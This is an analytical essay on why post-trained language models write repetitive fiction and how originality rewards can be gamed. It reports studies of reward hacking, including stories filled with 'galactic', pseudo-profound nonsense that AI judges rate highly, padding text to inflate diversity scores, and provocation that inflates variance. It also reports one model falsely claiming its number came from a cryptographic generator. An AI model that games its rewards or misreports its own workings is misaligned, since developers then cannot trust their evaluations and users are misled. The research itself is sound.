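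Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the same split between words and ideas in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. On story prompts, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the starting model to 0.80 in the finished "Think" version, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

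The released copies also show when the variety disappeared. The table gives each change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the starting model's level. The figures are averages over 15 tasks, only one of which was story writing.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

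Most of the loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on any preference data. Preference tuning reduced variety more in Instruct than in Think, perhaps because Think had little left to lose. Think had been trained on examples from only two other AI models, whereas Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determines the stage at which variety is lost. A developer in this position could change the raters, the pooling rule and the reward model and still get repetitive stories.

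This does not fully rule out average approval as a cause. The AI models that wrote the examples had probably been through preference training themselves, so Olmo may have picked up its effects from them. The later stages are also a poor test of the effect of human raters, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs and the reinforcement learning used answers that a program could check. The loss of variety came with better writing, as an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the starting model's more than 97 percent of the time. Versions that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning kept nearly all their variety on story prompts, but their stories were no better than the starting model's.

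In a larger model from the same developer, preference tuning had a clearer effect on fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the model from four stages of training continue the openings of human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and compared the results with the originals. Human writers tend to stay on one subject for a while and then jump to another. The starting model's continuations were 8 percent less uneven in this way than the human ones. The shortfall grew to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 22 percent after preference tuning. Differences in style between stories also shrank at both stages, from 6 times the human level to 0.84 times and then 0.49 times.

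The finished model continued *New Yorker* stories and amateur stories in almost the same style, which was closer to the amateurs'. This seems to fit what critics of average approval would expect, but Li and colleagues could not separate several possible causes. These include annotators who favour conventional text, instruction data full of practical prose, and reward models that do not account for literary tastes. They also did not ask readers whether the continuations seemed flat.

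The models' habit of reusing the same few words in stories has been just as hard to trace to its source. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models with prompts such as "Write a story." Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". These words are rare in published fiction and appear in only 3.8 percent of the stories used to train Olmo 3 after its initial training on general text.

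The words appeared in 8 percent of stories in the preference data, compared with 3 percent in the supervised examples. This difference does not show that raters like lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the comparisons would have given the model no reason to favour lighthouses. The researchers suspect instead that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content and settle on the safest stories left. If so, a safety measure would be causing some of the sameness, and changing how developers pool readers' opinions would not fix that.

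Nearly all this evidence concerns diversity, but Marco and colleagues cite a measure of originality, the Creativity Index, which is lower when more of a text can be pieced together from snippets on the web. Training on human preferences lowered the index by about 30 percent. This supports the view that preference training reduces originality somewhat, but the raters, the pooling and the reward model all contribute to that training, and the figure doesn't separate their effects.

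### The pooling rule

No published study appears to have kept the same raters and works, changed only how the ratings were pooled, and compared what the resulting systems wrote. The MFA experiment changed the readers, *Beyond Correctness* compared reward models, and the Olmo studies compared stages of training. The case against averaging itself still rests mostly on mathematics, which doesn't show how much of the sameness in real AI fiction comes from averaging.

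*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest data. It reports the preferences of 60 readers, who each judged 100 pairs of short creative texts, and examines both personal and collective preferences. Comparing one reader's taste with the group's can show how much individual difference is lost when ratings are pooled, but not whether a system trained on the most enthusiastic ratings would write better or more original stories than one trained on the mean.

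Many datasets can't be used for the comparison because they keep only a pooled result. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each annotator's judgements. Its example is HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that at first included only the mean scores of five annotators and later added the individual scores. The MFA study's public data also include every reader's vote on every pair. Researchers could use these votes to try different weights for trained and general readers, but not to test an upper-tail reward, because the readers only chose between two excerpts.

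## Whether a reward for originality can be gamed

A reward for originality is of little use if a policy can earn it without writing anything original. That would be a reason to keep average approval only if approval were harder to game, and approval has turned out to be easy to game for stories.

Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to write stories. Its only reward came from LitBench's reward model, which had learned from Reddit votes. They periodically tested the language model on EQ-Bench, a separate writing test scored by an AI judge. The reward kept rising, but the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

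LitBench uses Reddit votes to compare pairs of stories written for the same prompt. These votes can show that readers liked a galactic story once, but not that they would like one every time.

Baldo and colleagues then repeated the training with a method they call Dynalize, which adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent stories with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one habit at a time to a list. A judge model checks each new story against the list, and every habit it finds lowers the story's reward by 0.5 points. A penalty lapses once no story triggers it.

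| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Average reward-model score, steps 150 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalised model scored lower on the reward it was trained to maximise but higher on the outside test. The penalties targeted habits that the reward model had probably been encouraging. Characters exchanged lines that sounded deep but contradicted each other or went in circles. Stakes grew absurdly, as in a story where a sheep turns out to be a "world anchor" that keeps a continent from destruction. Stories continued past their endings with sentimental epilogues, and villains gave up their beliefs after one short speech.

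Some of what critics dislike in approval training isn't gaming in this sense. In an experiment in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), almost all readers enjoyed AI stories more than human ones, while those who understood kitsch as the researchers did rated the AI stories as kitschier. When one group of readers found the AI story kitschier, they preferred it 80 percent of the time, 28 percentage points more often than when they found the human story kitschier. The reward failed only if the developer was using enjoyment as a stand-in for artistic merit, rather than as the goal itself.

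A reward can have many weaknesses, and a policy doesn't necessarily exploit the worst one first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied AI judges of maths answers and found that the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already used it, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. If fiction is similar, developers should worry more about padding and grand-sounding phrases, which current models write very often, than about strings of random words, which they hardly ever write.

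### Nonsense that passes for originality

The cheapest way to score well for novelty or surprise is to stop making sense, since a string of random words is extremely improbable.

No published experiment appears to have trained a story-writing model on novelty or surprise alone until its writing became incoherent. The nearest case is Xiao and colleagues' bonus for spreading probability across many answers, which made a small model write gibberish. Ismayilzada and colleagues raised the weights on their diversity, novelty and surprise scores from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and saw no such collapse. Most of the improvement came at 0.5. Higher weights added little or made the results slightly worse, and quality barely fell.

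This is only limited reassurance, because their scores only set how much the model learned from responses that people had already written. The model never received scores for its own drafts during training, so it could not earn a reward by writing nonsense. The researchers had also removed responses with creativity ratings below 20, on a scale from 10 to 50. A developer could copy both precautions, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a policy trained on the surprise scores of its own new drafts, as in reinforcement learning.

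The training data may explain why these models gave more unsafe or toxic answers. About 1 percent of the training pairs came from tests in which people had to come up with malevolent ideas. The models may have learned from these pairs that nastiness is one way to be creative, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

Most proposals combine originality with a quality score, which is supposed to catch nonsense. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models could catch it. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports that he began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and references to the body, and asked the models to rate each version's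 literary quality out of 10.

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned first. One of the most extreme versions, which scored well, begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument also sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the models' rating of it.

Heilig published a first experiment in August 2025 and later tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In between, he noticed that GPT had started to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. If so, the fix covered his examples but not the underlying weakness. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may be better judges. Heilig also did not train a model on these ratings, so his tests show that an exploit exists but not that training would produce it. The stories Baldo and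 colleagues collected make it more likely that training would, since pseudo-profound dialogue, the first habit on their list, appeared after only ten training steps.

Human raters can be misled in a similar way. In *Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder* (2019), Turpin and colleagues showed people abstract pictures with randomly generated titles that sounded deep. People rated these pictures as more profound than similar pictures without titles, and plain titles had no such effect. The ratings were for profoundness, so they don't show that people also thought the pictures were better or more original. Still, a developer who asks raters for "depth" might get a model that is good at writing deep-sounding titles. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge told AFP, in response to Heilig's results, that it wasn't clear to him that human beings are so very different.

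A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject demanding stories along with muddled ones. If a developer makes the judge stricter to keep out nonsense, the judge may reject the difficult work that the originality reward was meant to protect.

### Variety on the surface

For a diversity reward, the cheapest exploit is to change the words and keep the idea. Li and colleagues, who designed DARLING, tried a version that measured an answer's diversity by its wording:

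diversity = four-word sequences found only in this answer / all four-word sequences in it

Suppose an answer contains 200 such sequences and half of them also appear in other answers. Its diversity is 0.5. If the policy pads the answer with 200 more sequences that appear in no other answer, its diversity rises to 300/400, or 0.75. DARLING multiplies diversity by quality, so the padding raises the reward by 50%, as long as the quality score doesn't fall.

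This is roughly what happened in maths training. After giving its final answer, the model added text about which part had seemed hard, what it had learned and how difficult it would rate the problem. A program checked only the answer, so the extra text carried no penalty. The model got 22.5 percent of problems right on the first attempt, slightly below the 23.4 percent it got with no diversity reward. With DARLING's usual classifier, which compares meanings, it got 26.9 percent.

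The damage from the same reward was less obvious on ordinary requests. In one test of creative writing, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to a standard opponent 71.9 percent of the time, about as often as it preferred the usual DARLING model (68.8 percent). A developer who looked only at quality would have missed that the model gave fewer distinct answers and that much of its new variety was in the wording. This version of the reward was weak, but the model still gave more distinct answers than one trained on quality alone.

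Measuring meaning makes the reward harder to game, but not impossible. Li and colleagues asked the larger Llama model four times to pick a number between 1 and 100, and it picked 53 every time. After DARLING training, it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of these four answers, it also said that a cryptographically strong random number generator had produced the number, although a language model on its own has no such generator. Li and colleagues regard varied explanations as a benefit when the answer repeats, but a user who wanted a number also gets a false account of where it came from. Four answers are too few to show that the diversity reward caused this, but a classifier that counts a new explanation as a new meaning would encourage it.

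Even a perfect measure of meaning would not have prevented the galactic stories, because DARLING compares only answers to the same prompt. A policy could write eight quite different plots about galactic empires for every prompt and get the full bonus each time. To stop this, a developer would also have to compare stories across prompts.

### Provocation and devoted followings

No one appears to have trained a creative model on audience variance or on an upper-tail reward, so no one has seen a policy exploit either reward, but their weaknesses are fairly easy to predict.

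A policy can raise audience variance by adding divisive content that makes a story no more original. Suppose ten readers all give a dull story a 5. The policy adds a jibe at one political party, after which half the readers give the story a 7 and the other half a 2. The mean falls to 4.5, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.5. With a variance bonus of λ = 0.5, the story's score rises from 5 to 5.75. The jibe raises the score whenever λ is above 0.2, which includes part of the range in which story B beat both A and C.

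The closest real evidence comes from social media. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which ranked posts by expected engagement, favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, but users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

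Hostility can count in a work's favour whether the measure is engagement or audience variance. An angry reply adds to a post's engagement, just as a score of 1 adds to the spread of a story's ratings. The two measures still differ, since a post that everyone loves gets high engagement but low variance. A policy that writes stories is more worrying than Twitter's algorithm because it can learn to write the provocation itself, while the algorithm could only choose among posts that people had written.

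An upper-tail reward avoids this, because a hostile reader can't raise the average of the top ratings, but devoted fans can inflate it. Suppose a theme has fans who give every story about it a 10, whatever its quality, and each story goes to ten readers chosen at random. If the reward averages the top 30 percent of ratings, three fans among the ten readers are enough for the maximum score.

| Fans as a share of all readers | Chance that a panel of ten includes at least three |
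|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 40% | 83% |

A policy trained this way would do best by always writing about the theme with the largest following. Other readers would get nothing they liked, and the reward would not reflect this. The result could be as monotonous as work optimised for average approval, except that it would repeat a favourite of 30 or 40 percent of readers instead of a compromise that most accept. If the ratings came from the public instead of hired raters, fans could also organise to vote together.

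Developers could reduce the problem by scoring each batch of stories by the share of readers who loved at least one story in it. Three stories loved by the same 30 percent of readers would then score 30 percent, while three stories loved by three separate groups of that size would score 90 percent. A policy could no longer gain by pleasing the same readers again. The drawback is that every reader would have to read the whole batch.

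### Whether originality can be written down

Many of these exploits work because the reward measures something that only correlates with originality. A more direct approach would be to write criteria for originality and have a judge model check each story against them.

Spangher and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well such criteria can capture human judgements. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields, including fiction, humour, journalism and mathematics. The judgements come from real decisions, such as readers' votes, editors' selections and prizes. For each kind of decision, the researchers compared a model trained on the texts with one limited to written criteria, as in the comparison for Reddit stories. They also estimated how much undiscovered criteria might add, using a method ecologists developed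 to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the preference that the researchers could predict in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. Annotators noticed that novelty was part of what the criteria missed. The criteria also tended to miss more in fields where more people took part in the judgement.

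In another result, the more weight a preference model gave to the written criteria, the more it lost of the preference those criteria didn't cover. Giving more weight to that preference did not make the model lose the criteria in the same way. A developer who adds "is original" to a list of ten criteria may therefore get a reward that follows the list more closely but people's response to new work less closely.

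The study measured which texts people chose, not which ones they thought original, so a criterion that predicts votes badly might still describe originality well. The criteria also predicted curated selections better than they predicted readers' votes, so they may suit a developer who wants to follow editors' choices.

It is probably easier to describe what isn't original than what is. "Avoid endings in which a stranger explains that the hero's crime secretly saved thousands of lives" is a clear instruction, and Dynalize produced a penalty very much like it. But avoiding every cliché on a list doesn't necessarily make a model's writing original, and the model may switch to unlisted clichés.

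### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize has the advantage that its list can grow as the policy finds new tricks. On their other task, counselling replies, Baldo and colleagues tested the obvious alternative of repairing the reward model once and starting again. They added about 15,000 pairs to the 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model. Each pair matched a good reply that had none of the listed habits with a reply that had at least one.

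The new reward model was just as easy to game. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed (78.6 percent, compared with 78.5 before). During training, the reward again rose while the outside score improved and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited were new. Nobody has tried this with an originality reward, but a developer who patches one against padding and pseudo-profound dialogue should expect the policy to find other habits to exploit.

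Changing penalties also put experimental writing at a disadvantage. The list for stories includes repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain, building a whole society as a metaphor for one emotion, and inserting logs or official documents into the text. These were bad habits in the model's stories, but good writers use all of them. Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, for example, contains a ship's log.

A penalty of 0.5 is also large. If the reward uses the usual Bradley-Terry scale, this penalty cancels the advantage of a story that 62% of readers prefer to its rival. So a story with a brilliant refrain could lose to a duller one without a refrain, even if a clear majority of readers preferred the story with the refrain.

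Baldo and colleagues accept that a habit can be harmless in one reply and become a problem only when most replies share it. Their judge nevertheless applies the same penalty to every story with the habit, however rare it has become, until it disappears from the stories they check. A penalty that grew with the share of recent stories containing the habit would fit their reasoning better. A refrain in one story out of 100 would then receive almost no penalty, while "galactic" in nearly all of them would receive a large one. This would also modestly reward originality, since a policy could avoid penalties by doing what it had not done recently.

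### Quality gates

A quality gate is meant to stop a policy from giving up sense for the sake of strangeness. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeGame*, built one into a system that writes small browser games, often as new versions of an earlier game. They had found that AI judges tended to give a creativity score of 7 out of 10 whatever they saw, and they worried that training on such scores would produce games that only "sound creative". An AI judge's opinion therefore makes up a small part of their score:

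| What the system scores | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the planned rules of play appear in the game | +0.20 |
| How much the rules differ from the previous version's | +0.25 |
| How new the rules are, compared with an archive of 774 | +0.20 |
| Creativity, according to a language model | +0.15 |
| Whether the game runs properly | +0.10 |
| Changes to appearance only | −0.15 |
| Missing basic features | −0.10 |

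The system then multiplies the total by 0.25 if the game's playability score is below 0.6, and by 0.5 if the game fails a test of whether it runs.

These are reductions, whereas a strict gate would give a failed game zero, so a game that fails can still earn something for originality. Suppose a game gets full marks for its rules and creativity but crashes, and loses points only for that. It keeps half of 0.80, or 0.40. A game that runs perfectly but earns only 30 percent of the same points scores 0.34, which is less than the broken game.

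The test is also quite easy to pass. The full version opens the game in a browser, sends a few inputs and checks that something appears on the screen without errors. If no browser is available, the system only inspects the code for common faults. Ma, Wang and colleagues argue that a policy can't game the test because the test runs the actual code. Running the code is a good way to detect crashes, but a tedious game can still pass.

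The archive may be the more useful idea for fiction. The system can add the rules of successful new games to it, so the same invention should earn less for novelty the next time. An archive of a model's own stories would have lowered the reward for each further galactic story, which comparisons within one prompt do not do. If the archive also held published books, the reward would come closer to measuring originality in the ordinary sense.

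The evidence that this works is thin. The score updates a memory of what has succeeded before but does not retrain the underlying model, so it has not been tested under strong optimisation. Ma, Wang and colleagues had stored 88 games in 71 families, so most families contained only one version, and they support their claims mainly with four case studies.

Fiction has no equivalent of a software crash. A program can check whether a sonnet has 14 lines, but a gate for most stories would have to rely on a reward model or an AI judge, with the weaknesses that Heilig found. A developer's best option may be to set the gate low, so that it only has to exclude stories that nearly everyone would call failures. A story that four readers in ten love would then have a good chance of getting through, whereas a high gate would again select for approval.

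### Judges kept out of training

A developer can also leave one judge out of training and use it only to check progress, which shows when gaming has begun but doesn't prevent it. In the experiment with Reddit's reward model, stopping at the best EQ-Bench score would have avoided a loss of about four points, though the model would still have been worse than the one trained with changing penalties.

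Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied this arrangement for stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained a large judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs and then froze it. They trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, and used the smaller judges' choices to train story-writing policies. The large judge never gave a policy any reward, so they could use its ratings to check whether the stories were improving.

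One of the smaller judges, which reasoned before each verdict, agreed with the large judge on 83 percent of pairs of human stories. A policy trained on its choices rose to 803 on a chess-style rating by the large judge, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a policy that used a version of the same judge with no training in judging stories was rated 542. A judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning produced a much better policy, which peaked at 961.

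More widely, a judge's accuracy on existing stories was a poor guide to the quality of a policy trained on its choices. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues had trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. A judge of originality could likewise do well on a test set of published fiction and still be easy for a policy to exploit.

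The check is only as reliable as the judge the developer holds back. The smaller judges learned from the large one, which had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with them 79 percent of the time, so all of them could overrate the same kind of story. The researchers' limited check with a different AI judge was inconclusive.

Some of the evidence for originality rewards has a similar flaw. During DARLING's training, Li and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether two answers differed in meaning. It was trained on the same human annotations as the classifier that NoveltyBench later used to count distinct answers. If the policy had learned to exploit a quirk of the first classifier, the second might well have missed it. Ismayilzada and colleagues scored their finished models with the same formulas for novelty, diversity and surprise that they had used in training. Human raters also compared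 the models, which is a more independent test, but for each prompt they saw only the four responses per model with the best automatic scores.

A more convincing check would use a judge that has little in common with the reward. For a policy trained on differences between drafts, this could be a search for similar plots in a large library of published fiction. It could also be a group of experienced readers, as long as each reads many of the model's stories, written for different prompts. A reader would probably have noticed the galaxies after three or four stories.
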